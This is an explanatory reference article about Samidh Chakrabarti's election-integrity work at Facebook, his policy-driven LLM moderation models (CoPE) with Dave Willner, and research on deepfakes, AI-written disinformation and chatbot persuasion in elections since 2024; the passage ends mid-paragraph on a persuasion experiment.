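# Samidh Chakrabarti on Generative AI and Election Integrity

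## Chakrabarti's election work and public statements

Samidh Chakrabarti is a technology product manager who founded and led Civic Integrity, the team that handled Facebook's product work on elections. He has since worked on AI hardware, held a fellowship at Stanford University and co-founded Zentropi, a company that builds AI tools for sorting online content. Few people have both run election defences for a network of some three billion users and later built products with the AI systems that now worry election officials. But nearly everything he has said on the record about elections dates from 2018, when he spoke for Facebook and the main worries were fake accounts and false news.

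The newer worry is generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI system trained on large amounts of text that can read instructions and write answers. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, from the civil society alliance CIVICUS, points out that the term does not cover AI-written text. Disinformation is a broader and older category that covers any false or misleading material spread with intent to deceive, however it was made.

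### Career

Chakrabarti worked in AI research before he worked on elections. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's profile *Samidh Chakrabarti*, he worked on planetary robotics and network optimization at MIT's AI Lab, then studied the history of science and technology policy at Oxford and Cambridge. At Google he was product lead for civic engagement, responsible for politics and elections features worldwide. He also worked at X, Google's lab for speculative projects, where he helped choose the company's next large AI investment.

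Chakrabarti worked at Facebook from 2015 to 2021. In platform work, election integrity means protecting voters and the vote from deception, interference, intimidation and suppression. Part of this is content moderation, or deciding which posts to remove, label, limit or leave alone. Much of the rest is engineering and planning, such as building systems that catch fake accounts, checking who is buying political advertisements, and deciding in advance how the company will respond if a false voting date starts to spread the night before a poll. BuzzFeed News quoted his team's brief as "helping to protect the democratic process" and cutting the spread of viral misinformation and fake accounts. The Tech Policy Press profile *Samidh Chakrabarti* also includes humanitarian crises in the team's work. Five former employees have said that members took an informal oath to put the public's interest ahead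 of Facebook's, and that Chakrabarti often referred to it.

In December 2020, shortly after the US election, The Information reported from internal memos that Facebook was dispersing the team's roughly 300 members into a larger organisation called Central Integrity, under the vice president Guy Rosen. The team had been at the centre of disputed decisions about posts by Donald Trump and about Facebook's influence in fragile countries such as Myanmar. Chakrabarti was on leave, and The Information expected, based on the memos, that he would look for a new role when he returned. Rosen later denied that Facebook had disbanded the team and said the company had folded it into a bigger one so that other areas, such as health, could use its methods.

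After Facebook, he became chief product officer of Groq, which makes specialised chips for running AI models. He then joined Stanford's Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies as a non-resident fellow. He also has a role at the Integrity Institute, an organisation for people who do this kind of platform work. The institute's page *Samidh Chakrabarti* lists him as chair of its board, while Stanford's profile puts him on the institute's advisory board. Either way, the institute's positions on AI and elections are not evidence of his own.

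At Stanford, Chakrabarti worked with Dave Willner, another former Facebook employee, on using LLMs for content moderation. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner traces Zentropi, which the two founded, to that work. They use policy-driven classification, in which a model takes a written content policy and a post and classifies the post according to that policy.

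### The January 2018 essay

Chakrabarti's fullest account of what can go wrong between platforms and voters is a post he wrote for Facebook's Hard Questions series a little over a year after the 2016 US election (Chakrabarti, 2018). It addressed the question "What effect does social media have on democracy?" Harbath (2018), then Facebook's policy lead for global elections, introduced it with three essays by outside writers and warned readers that not all of them agreed with the company. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought social media platforms were, on balance, "terrific" for democracy. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, complained that the companies' reluctance to release real data had left the debate ill-informed.

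Chakrabarti named five threats, beginning with foreign interference, which he called the elephant in the room. Russian entities had set up fake Pages around the 2016 election and published 80,000 posts, which reached around 126 million people in the United States over two years. He wrote that Facebook had been "far too slow" to see the abuse and "should have done better". In response, Facebook planned to make advertising more transparent by letting anyone see the ads a Page was running, requiring organisations placing election ads to confirm who they were, and keeping those ads in a searchable archive. Chakrabarti acknowledged that the wrong kind of transparency could expose human rights activists who use Facebook in dangerous places.

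He also expected transparency to help with micro-targeting, in which a campaign shows different messages to different small groups. A dishonest campaign can use it to spread toxic messages without answering for them in public, which he called "an even more pernicious problem than foreign interference". This was a striking ranking for a Facebook manager to publish, because the company's business was selling narrowly targeted advertising. Ad disclosure addresses only part of the problem, though, because it covers what a campaign pays to promote but not ordinary posts that users share.

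Chakrabarti's example of false news came from Australia, where a made-up story said that the first Muslim woman in the country's parliament had refused to lay a wreath on a national day of remembrance. People flooded her Facebook Page with abuse. He rejected the idea of Facebook filtering out misinformation on its own judgment, because the company did not want to be one of the "arbiters of truth". Facebook would instead make false stories easier to report, show users more about where their news came from, and cut off hoaxers' income. It would also work on distribution, which is how content reaches people through feeds, shares, advertisements, calls or messages. Once an outside fact checker labelled a story false, Facebook could reduce its future impressions by 80%.

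That last figure is the most concrete claim in the essay, but it covers only "future" views. The reduction starts once a fact checker has reached a verdict, so it leaves out everyone who saw the story before then. For a hoax about tomorrow's vote, that could be most of the audience. Chakrabarti wrote that misinformation campaigns were professional operations that would keep trying to game the system, and that the battle would never end.

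He was more sceptical about echo chambers, the worry that people on social media meet only views they already hold. He cited a Reuters Institute finding that 44% of Americans who use social media for news see sources from both left and right, more than twice the rate among people who don't use it. He thought the harder problem was how people respond to opposing views. Research by Walter Quattrociocchi, Antonio Scala and Sunstein had found that users are drawn to information that fits their preferred story and reject what undermines it, and other work suggested that showing someone a single article from the other side can strengthen their existing view. Facebook was therefore testing Related Articles, a feature that showed a range of perspectives beside a story, and he said, "We'll see if it helps."

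Political harassment gave him the most trouble. Some of the harassers are governments. He described a citizen who posted a video critical of the authorities and was then visited by police to inspect his taxes. Facebook was leaving up hateful posts by government officials on the ground that citizens deserved to know about them, though he granted that reasonable people might disagree. The company planned to hire more than 10,000 people that year for safety and security, but he still expected the problem to last. In one of his few early remarks about the limits of AI, he explained that the cultural nuances of political intimidation were hard for machines to interpret, and he called policing such content worldwide "an open research problem".

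He wrote that unequal participation worried him most. Women are a majority of the population but took less part in public political discussion on Facebook than men. A politician who reads the platform as a sample of public opinion will mistake the views of a few for the views of many, vulnerable groups may go unnoticed, and fringe groups may look mainstream. His team had studied why women took part less and changed the privacy design of some civic features in response. Women's participation rose but had not reached men's. Unlike the usual election threats, this harm can occur without any false statements, and remedies for false news would not address it.

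He also cited some benefits, which Facebook had measured itself. The company estimated that its 2016 registration drive led more than 2 million people to register to vote. Millions used Voting Plan, a tool for previewing a local ballot, and their knowledge of that ballot rose by over 6% on average. He concluded that social media "amplifies human intent", both good and bad, and said he wished he could guarantee that the good would win, but couldn't.

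### Statements on the 2018 elections

Later that year Chakrabarti spoke publicly for Facebook on election security, and his tone was more confident. Facebook's *Q&A on Upcoming US and Brazil Elections* (2018) is the transcript of a press call held in September, 48 days before the US midterms. He told reporters that advances in machine learning allowed Facebook to block millions of fake accounts a day, most of them within minutes of their creation. From October to March the company had blocked or removed almost 1.3 billion. He also cited a Stanford study which found that interactions with fake news sites on Facebook had fallen by more than half since 2016, and he credited the company's efforts. The decline may well be real, but it does not by itself show what caused it.

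His staff had been rehearsing for problems that could arise around the election. One was a surge of voter suppression in the last days before the vote, such as posts telling people they could vote by text message. Another was a sharp rise in Pages run from abroad that promoted election content. He said the biggest change since 2016 was that Facebook now built systems to look for such problems before they grew. A reporter on the call asked about false stories that move from Facebook to WhatsApp, the company's encrypted messaging service, where journalists and fact checkers cannot follow them. He did not answer the question, saying only that the work covered all of Facebook's apps and referring the reporter to WhatsApp's team.

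The company's showpiece was a "war room" at its California headquarters. In *Fighting Election Interference in Real Time*, Chakrabarti (2018) described more than two dozen specialists there watching dashboards for signs of voter suppression, spam, foreign interference and posts that broke the rules. In Brazil, a false post claiming that protests had moved election day from 7 to 8 October had begun to go viral when Facebook's systems detected it. Staff removed it in under an hour and other versions within two hours. After the first-round results, the systems detected a spike in hate speech that seemed meant to incite violence against people from the country's Northeast, and moderators removed those posts within two hours of the alert.

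He made the same case for speed in interviews. In WAMC's *Facebook Exploited By Influence Campaigns Tries To Clamp Down With War Room* (2018), he said that putting everyone together shortened the time between finding a problem and acting on it, and he told Fortune (2018) that in an election "every moment counts". He told NBC News, in a story carried by NBC Boston, that the company was "much more effective than we used to be". The Brazilian cases show that the team could act within hours on a clear-cut falsehood. But Facebook chose which cases to describe, and Chakrabarti did not report in his post how many people saw the false date before the team acted or how many posts the systems missed.

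These 2018 statements are also his most direct public remarks on AI and elections, and in them he describes AI as a defence. He called fake accounts "the root cause of so many issues" and said AI was getting better at blocking them. He wrote that security remained "an arms race", a phrase he had also used on the September call. Neither the call nor the post mentions AI-made content.

### After Facebook

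Chakrabarti's only traceable comment on the 2020 election came two years later, after he had left Facebook. On 18 August 2022 he wrote on Twitter about the plans that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had announced for that year's midterms. He objected that the plans omitted any mention of temporary ranking changes, which are short-term adjustments to which posts the feed shows first. He called this a "big step backwards from 2020" and said it "matters much more than any specific content moderation policy" for keeping a shared sense of reality. *Facebook Election Backsliding*, a dossier by Accountable Tech, an advocacy group critical of the company, reproduces the post.

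The dossier also includes an example of such a change. After the November 2020 vote, Facebook ranked news from authoritative outlets above hyperpartisan sources. It reversed the change in December, although some employees asked to keep it, and a spokesman said the measure had always been temporary. Accountable Tech also says that Meta cut its core election staff by 80%, from 300 people to 60. That comparison is less reliable because the 300 were drawn from across the company in 2020, while the 60 were those who worked mainly on elections in 2022, when others still spent part of their time on them.

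Chakrabarti's two-sentence post in 2022 is the only time he compared the tools of election work as an independent critic. He considered the way the feed ranks posts much more important than the rules for individual posts, though so short a post is thin evidence of his settled view. In 2018, as an employee, he had described labels, ad disclosure and demotion without saying which mattered most. If his 2022 judgment is right, a better way of applying content rules, which he has worked on since, would help an election less than changing what the feed promotes.

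Dated statements by Chakrabarti from 2022 to 2026 about deepfakes or AI-generated disinformation in elections are not easy to find, so it is unknown whether he thinks the threat is overstated or neglected. His main 2024 article, written with Willner, is about using LLMs to moderate content and does not discuss elections.

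## Using language models to apply written content rules

Platforms have usually moderated posts by writing rules, paying people to label posts by those rules, and training software to imitate the labels. When the rules change, much of that work has to be redone. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) proposed policy-driven classification, which skips the labeling and training. The platform gives an off-the-shelf LLM the written policy as its prompt, and can then change the rules by editing the document.

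They argued that large labelling teams are hard to set up and slow to retrain, and that the work damages moderators' mental health. People are also less consistent than one might expect. In a talk transcribed in *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI* (Iyer, 2024), Willner recalled asking 12 experienced Facebook employees to decide, without conferring, which images to report as child sexual abuse. They agreed about 40% of the time.

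### Six tips for writing a policy

LLMs lack an intuitive sense of human norms and tend to "lose the plot" in long instructions. Willner and Chakrabarti offered six tips for writing policies that a model can follow.

They recommend Markdown, a simple way of marking headings, lists and bold type in plain text, because models are trained on a lot of it. They also recommend putting key terms in bold every time they appear.

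The tip about the order of categories matters most for results. A model puts a post in the first category whose definition it meets, even if the post also fits a later one. Willner and Chakrabarti therefore put the most common categories first, which usually means starting with what the platform allows. They put a narrow category before the broader one that contains it, for example child sexual abuse material before sexual content. They also move a category up if missing a case would be especially bad, because this makes the model more likely to use it.

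These rules can conflict. Threats against voters belong near the bottom because they are rare, but missing one could be dangerous, which is a reason to put them near the top. Moving them up will catch more real threats but also wrongly flag more jokes, so the order is partly a choice about which mistakes the platform would rather make.

The remaining tips are about reasoning and definitions:

- Tell the model to work step by step, and explain how each section relates to the one before, so that it can follow the logic.
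- Define important terms and reuse them. Without a list of protected groups, a model may overlook gender or start protecting hobbyists.
- Use several narrow categories instead of one broad one. When a broad category gives bad results, it is hard to find what confused the model.
- Give examples of what each category leaves out as well as what it covers, usually with the exclusions first, so that the model sees both sides of the boundary.

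Willner and Chakrabarti drew these tips from their own experiments and gave no measurements. Spotify researchers Palla, Redondo García and colleagues tested some of the same ideas in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), using GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 labelled playlist requests. They rewrote the policy in several styles while keeping its meaning nearly the same. A version with bullet points and sections scored highest and a wordy one scored lowest, which supports the advice about formatting. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, had almost identical overall accuracy (about 79%) but gave different answers to some of the same requests. A light edit to a platform's rules could therefore change which posts are removed without changing overall accuracy.

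Willner and Chakrabarti called the method "quite brittle" and said the policies could be onerous to maintain and too repetitive for people to read easily. General-purpose LLMs also cost too much per decision and were too slow to check posts in real time. Willner and Chakrabarti thought a new kind of model, specialised in interpreting policies, could solve the cost and speed problems.

### A threat against a party's voters

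The article's sample hate-speech policy shows how much depends on definitions. Suppose a post says that anyone who votes for a certain party deserves a beating outside the polling station. The policy lists race, religion, sex and several other traits as protected characteristics, but lists political ideology and political party as non-protected.

The model starts with HS0, Non-Hateful Text, which covers any text that doesn't mention a protected class or characteristic. A party's voters are neither, so the model labels the post HS0 and stops before reaching HS1, Hate Crime Text. The post wouldn't have fit HS1 anyway, because HS1 excludes threats of violence against a non-protected class. If the post had threatened the party's Muslim voters, HS1 would have applied.

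This is a reasonable result for a hate-speech policy, as long as nobody reads "non-hateful" as "allowed". The platform needs a separate policy for threats. The sample also shows how easily errors get into these documents, since the last item on the list of what HS1 includes is an exclusion. The draft below is this reference's own illustration of Willner and Chakrabarti's tips.

> A **voter** is someone the text identifies as having voted, planning to vote, or supporting a party or candidate. An **election worker** is someone the text identifies as running a polling place or counting ballots. If the text meets ET0, apply ET0 and stop. Otherwise, check ET1. **ET0 (No Election Threat)** is text with no threat, plan or call to hurt or frighten a **voter** or **election worker** over an election. **ET1 (Election Threat)** is text that contains such a threat, plan or call. ET1 includes threats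 to injure people who vote for a named party and calls to bring weapons to a polling place to scare **voters** away. ET1 does not include violent figures of speech about winning ("we will crush them on Tuesday"), or news reports or complaints that quote someone else's threat.

The post about the beating now gets ET1. "They had better stay home on Tuesday" is harder to classify because it could be a threat or a taunt. It doesn't identify anyone as a voter, so the draft would probably allow it. Better wording can't fully fix this. In his 2024 talk, Willner pointed out that calling someone an elephant might mean they are old, fat, wise or Republican, and that only the relationship between the two people determines which.

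### CoPE, the specialised model

Chakrabarti and Willner later built the kind of model they had called for. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They estimate that it is about 1% of the size of the largest models. They trained Google's Gemma 2 to take any policy and any post and answer 1 if the post meets the policy's criteria or 0 if it doesn't.

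Ordinary classifiers learn what hate speech tends to look like, regardless of the policy. To prevent this, the team trained the model on the same posts under policies that required opposite answers, a method it calls contradictory example training. For example, a mild insult about someone's nationality breaks a policy against microaggressions but is allowed under one that bans only violent threats. Because the post alone doesn't determine the answer, the model has to use the policy.

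This method works only if the policies are clear enough for different readers to reach the same answer. The team drafted a policy, had another LLM reword it, and used SafetyKit, a moderation tool that uses GPT-4, to apply both versions to the same posts. They checked the posts where the results differed, clarified the policy, and repeated the process until the results closely matched. They then wrote stricter and looser variants. Zentropi's *CoPE-A* (2024), the technical summary released with the model, reports about 60,000 labels in total.

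This saved a great deal of human labelling, but if SafetyKit made the same mistake under both wordings, the reviewers would not have seen it. Such mistakes could have ended up in both the training data and the answers the team used to score the model.

The team tested the model on posts and policy variants it had not seen. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged posts that break the policy) and recall (the share of violating posts that the model flags).

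| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, internal | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, external (Ethos) | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

These results are strong for such a small model, but CoPE only tied with GPT-4o on Ethos, the only outside benchmark in the table. Two older safety models with fixed categories came within two points of CoPE on that benchmark. The team also tested CoPE on violent threats and drug sales, but the paper does not give separate scores for them.

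Violent threats are the category closest to election intimidation, and Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the May 2026 summary of a successor model, gives scores for violence. CoPE-B scored 0.75, clearly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.66 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.51. However, three in ten of the posts CoPE-B flagged did not break the policy, and it missed about a fifth of the posts that did. Its average score over all seven subjects was 0.81, slightly above GPT-5.4's 0.78.

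Chakrabarti and colleagues report that CoPE takes less than 200 milliseconds per decision. They also say that a model slower than 100 milliseconds can't filter posts in real time, so the figure does not show that CoPE meets their standard. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, found in its own tests that CoPE-B takes well under a second. Chatbots need a different approach because users see an answer while the model is still writing it. Zentropi's *Enabling Streaming Classification* describes an add-on that scores text as it appears, which the company recommends only as an early warning.

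The paper lists other weaknesses. The team trained and tested CoPE only in English and had not systematically checked whether it treats demographic groups differently. CoPE also gives no reasons for its answers. That is a real loss, because Willner had argued in his 2024 talk that LLMs could explain each decision, which human moderators often can't.

Both lead authors have a commercial interest in these results because their company, Zentropi, sells services that use CoPE. Outsiders can download and check the text models. Engineers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, wanted to evaluate CoPE-B after deploying its predecessor, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy CoPE-B-A4B on LiftWing*. However, ROOST warns that no reliable benchmarks exist for comparing models that accept any policy.

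Willner has made the boldest claims for the company. In a January 2026 article for Tech Policy Press, he said he had taken about an hour to build a labeler, a policy paired with the model, that caught requests for AI tools to undress real people, and that it performed well on examples from X. He had not tested it on a second dataset, where he expected somewhat lower accuracy. He still concluded that platforms that fail to stop this abuse have chosen to allow it. That may be fair for requests whose wording is as distinctive as he describes, but election falsehoods vary more from place to place, and identifying them often requires facts outside the post.

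### Voting dates, cloned voices and fake accounts

False claims about how to vote seem well suited to written rules. Integrity Institute's *Election Misinformation* notes that they are often easier to fact-check than other political claims, because they contradict objective facts such as the date of the vote. Some can be recognised without looking anything up, such as "Republicans vote on Tuesday, Democrats vote on Wednesday", an example from the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (Harper, 2024). A policy could prohibit posts that give different parties different voting days.

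Judging most cases requires current facts. "Polls close at seven" may be true in one county and false in the next. Chakrabarti and colleagues deliberately left out policies that require judging whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Zentropi says CoPE-B can't identify misinformation unless the text it receives includes the relevant facts. For the 2018 Brazilian hoax about election day, one line giving the correct date would probably have been enough. For local elections, the platform would need up-to-date polling places and hours from every authority. If a court extended voting hours, the model might flag accurate posts until someone updated the policy.

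Aspen Digital's *Hyperlocal Voter Suppression* (2024) recommends that platforms set up channels for election officials to flag false claims about voting rules and sites. Officials could also use them to supply the facts. Aspen Digital warns that local falsehoods may spread too little to trigger tools that look for viral posts, and that influence campaigns may vary their wording to avoid detection. A cheap model that checks the meaning of every post could help with both problems, and this is probably the most promising election use for CoPE.

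It is much less useful against a cloned voice. CoPE-B accepts only text, and a transcript can be identical whether the candidate or a machine spoke the words. Zentropi also offers a version that handles images and video, but it does not mention audio. The scores in Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM* come from a text test, so they don't show how well the model judges images. Some deception also bypasses social media. The Brennan Center describes robocalls that told people on the day of Texas's 2020 presidential primary that voting would take place a day later.

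CoPE assesses one post at a time, so a platform would still need separate systems to find fake accounts. For example, a hundred fake accounts might each post an ordinary complaint about queues at polling stations. No single post would break a rule, so the platform would have to look for evidence of coordination in when the accounts were created, who controls them and how they act together.

### Who writes the rules, and what mistakes cost

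Platforms and communities that use CoPE write their own policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues hope this will let small communities set their own standards instead of adopting those of large companies. They acknowledge that this doesn't settle what people should be allowed to say and makes the question harder to avoid. Willner expects more fights over values as enforcement improves, because the choice of rules will matter more.

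Many small platforms have no policy staff, so ROOST hosts "policy packs", which are ready-made rules from contributors that include OpenAI and the Christchurch Call Foundation. These packs are useful, but if many platforms adopted the same one for elections, a few organisations could set the rules for much of the political debate online.

Palla and colleagues worry that platforms will favour rules that models can process easily over rules that suit their users. In a November 2025 post about toxic speech, Zentropi made a practical case for concrete rules, arguing that policies should describe visible features of a post rather than ask moderators to predict its effects. For elections, that would mean replacing "undermines trust in the vote" with a rule such as "says that officials will not count postal ballots". The second version is easier to apply consistently, but it covers fewer posts,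 and the claim it describes is sometimes true.

Governments could misuse the same technology. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a Freedom House finding that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech, and they admit that CoPE could make such censorship more effective. They propose licences that prohibit mass surveillance but recognise that these would be hard to enforce. Zentropi later released CoPE-B under a more permissive licence, with surveillance listed only as a discouraged use. Willner has warned that lawmakers may try to dictate moderation prompts, which he thinks is probably a bad idea.

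Even with well-chosen rules, errors could affect a lot of political speech, because real violations are rare. Suppose one post in a thousand contains a genuine threat, and a model catches 79% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other posts. In a million posts, it would catch 790 threats and flag 9,990 posts that contain no threat. The 1% is an assumption, not a measured rate for CoPE, but the example shows how a model with a good test score can still cause many wrongful removals. During an election, a successful appeal may come too late to matter.

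Willner responds to concerns about errors and bias by arguing that human moderators have these problems too, and that staff turnover makes theirs harder to study. A single model's errors are at least stable enough to measure and correct. This is a good reason to test models carefully, but a stable bias against one dialect or party would affect every post the model checks. Zentropi advises against using CoPE-B for high-stakes decisions without human review. It has also described a setup that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers, although this would not catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

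### The advice to AI developers

Chakrabarti and Willner's article is mainly about judging content that already exists. Harper's 2024 recommendations are for companies that make generative AI tools, and many aim to stop deceptive material before anyone can post it. He wants developers to prohibit realistic fakes of political figures and events, and to not release tools that clone real people's voices. He also recommends that they ban the use of their products for political campaigning, at least in the short term.

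The two approaches overlap in enforcement. Harper recommends classifiers that check both the user's request and the model's output, and Zentropi lists this as a use for CoPE. But Harper also asks for measures that no classifier provides, including escalating restrictions on repeat offenders, an appeals process, contact with election officials, and staff who know the country concerned.

Harper suggests that companies that can't yet tell deceptive fakes from harmless ones may want to ban realistic political images, audio and video more broadly, though this would also block some satire. He recommends watermarks to help platforms recognise AI-made content, but notes that people can remove them and that many models don't add them, so platforms and messaging services have duties too. Aspen Digital recommends that messaging services explicitly ban local voter suppression, a rule that platforms could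 also include in the policies they give to a model.

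## What elections since 2024 show about generative AI

Nearly half of the world's people had the chance to vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, just after tools for making realistic text, images and voices became cheap and widely available. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), many experts warned that generative AI could flood voters with deepfakes and made-up evidence of fraud, and an analysis by the website Just Security has renewed the warning for the 2026 US midterms. Those who share this concern argue that convincing fakes used to take skill and money, but almost anyone can now produce them in bulk. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer and whistleblower, says in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that an information operation can now achieve, for "super, super cheap", a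 quality that was impossible in 2016.

Sceptics answer that production was never the main obstacle to disinformation. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that AI makes false content cheaper to create but no cheaper to distribute. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, add that people who see a political message rarely change their minds because of it. Both sides accept that the tools work, but they disagree about whether the cost of making fakes was limiting disinformation.

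### Deepfakes

In the best-known case of 2024, voters received a recorded phone call before New Hampshire's presidential primary that January, in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, fined the person responsible $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a human impersonator could have recorded the message about as easily, and that rules against such calls had existed for years. The call could also only work if voters believed that Biden had phoned them personally, and it is unclear how many did.

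Kapoor and Narayanan also reviewed all 78 cases in a database kept by the magazine WIRED. WIRED's *AI Election Project Methodology and Submission Information* explains that the magazine listed only cases where it or other outlets were highly certain that someone had used generative AI, for example because the creator admitted it or a dead politician appeared to endorse a candidate. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that 39 of the cases showed no intent to deceive, including parodies, wrong answers from chatbots, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. For the other 39, they estimated that making similar material without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most.

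That estimate is convincing for a single video, but it matters less for an operation that wants a thousand videos, or one video in twenty languages, because the savings add up.

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, counted more incidents, 215, in *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025). Its researchers searched media coverage for political uses of generative AI in all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, and found at least one in four-fifths of them. Candidates and parties produced 25% of the incidents and foreign actors 20%, while 46% had no known source. The coverage described 69% of the incidents as harmful. The count includes more than deepfake disinformation, although CIVICUS describes all 215 incidents that way. CIVICUS itself reports that 38% of the incidents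 involving national parties and candidates were beneficial.

Neither count measures AI's effect on elections. Both depend on someone noticing an item and recognising it as AI-made, so they miss most private messages, fakes good enough to pass as real, and much of what happens in countries with few reporters. WIRED expected its list to be an undercount. Each incident also counts once, however many people saw it. IPIE (2025) acknowledged when it released the figures that the effect of any technology on a particular election remains hard to measure.

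In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for why 2024 brought fewer deceptive deepfakes than experts had predicted. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact checkers, officials and political consultants. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, because a hidden fake could bring legal trouble or damage their reputations. On this account, social pressure did the most to limit deceptive deepfakes, and it can change faster than the economics of distribution.

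In the United States, that pressure seems to have weakened. *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections*, on Schneier on Security, notes that the president has posted AI-made images of himself as pope on official accounts. By October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 during the 2024 cycle. Xinhua reports that the project considers its 2026 figures an underestimate, and that many of the ads did not disclose that they used AI. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Chris Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, reports that the vast majority of the ads came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in invented scenes.

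If most of that money went on airtime and placement, as it usually does in political advertising, the spending supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that reaching voters is still expensive, though well-funded campaigns can afford it. The figures date from before the vote on 3 November, so they measure how much campaigns used these ads, not whether the ads changed anyone's vote.

Deepfakes can also give people an excuse to reject real evidence, which researchers call the liar's dividend. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that in 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed a real crowd of Kamala Harris supporters was AI-generated. Counts of AI-made content miss this harm because the crowd was real. After a deepfake ad appeared in the 2026 Texas race between Ken Paxton and James Talarico, experts told Josephine Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, that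 voters might start to doubt genuine footage. Chatbots are little help in settling such doubts. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes Brennan Center tests in which most chatbots could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

Chakrabarti is not known to have commented on any of these cases.

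### Mass-produced disinformation

Simon and Altay identify three premises behind the fear of a flood of AI-written falsehoods. The first, which they accept for the sake of argument, is that AI will help people who produce misinformation more than those who produce reliable information.

The second is that the extra material will reach people and hold their attention, which Simon and Altay call the main bottleneck. Voters already see more political messages than they can take in, and most rely on a few sources they trust. The internet had plenty of false stories before generative AI, and many of them had almost no readers. More supply would matter only if people wanted more misinformation than they could already find, and Simon and Altay see no sign of that. The people who consume most of it tend to seek it out because it fits what they already believe.

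The third premise is that the material will persuade those who see it. Simon and Altay dispute this with decades of research into political campaigns. A review of 40 field experiments put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections at zero. Another study exposed 1.7 million persuadable voters to an average of 754 ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. Simon and Altay argue that better-looking fakes would make little difference because people judge a claim by who makes it, so a blurry phone video shared by the BBC will have more influence than a polished one from a stranger.

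This is a strong case against the idea that AI text will swing a national election by changing what people think of the candidates. It is weaker on voter suppression, because someone given a false polling date can lose their vote by turning up on the wrong day, without changing any political opinion. Simon and Altay also acknowledge that AI content could have more influence where little other information circulates, which may be true of some local contests.

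Production and distribution may also be more closely linked than the sceptics assume. Daepp and colleagues found that AI helped propagandists work across languages and avoid detection. One technique, which researchers call AIPasta, rewrites a message in many slightly different ways so that it looks like the independent opinions of many people. Taiwanese fact checkers and officials worried less about any one false claim than about such efforts to make a view seem more common than it was. If rewording gets a campaign past a platform's filters, making text easier to produce has also made it easier to distribute.

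An Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026 is an even harder case for the sceptics. According to Ahmed, operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated news stories, which they tried to place in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. Simon and Altay had argued that AI can do little to make a source seem more trustworthy, but these operatives relied on the trust that readers already had in real publications. However, publication doesn't show that many people read or believed the stories, and OpenAI did catch the operation.

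Platform data could settle some of this, but little of it is public. According to CIVICUS, Meta found that AI-made content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact checkers reviewed on its services in 2024. That figure is reassuring, but it leaves out everything the fact checkers didn't see, and other large platforms published nothing comparable. In *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) accept that AI did not bring the predicted catastrophe to the 2024 US election, but argue that the missing data makes firm conclusions difficult.

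Some researchers think the focus on election results is too narrow. Jackson and Woolley (2025) predict three slower harms in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*. AI could replace much of the communication between citizens and politicians, which would weaken representation. It could concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy remained. And it could take more income from struggling news organisations. Counting fakes in a single election couldn't confirm or refute these forecasts. The sceptics' evidence on persuasion doesn't address them either, because they don't depend on anyone being fooled by a particular post. Felix Simon, one of the leading sceptics, similarly argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to have much influence on results soon but could steadily erode trust in institutions.

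Chakrabarti wrote about professional misinformation campaigns in 2018, but he has made no traceable statement about AI-written ones.

### Persuasion by chatbot

Most of the research behind the sceptics' case concerns ads and other one-way messages. A chatbot can answer a voter's objections one by one, and two large experiments published in December 2025 suggest that this makes a difference.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) first released the experiment in *Science* as a preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Tens of thousands of UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 LLMs, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3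 points, and those told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

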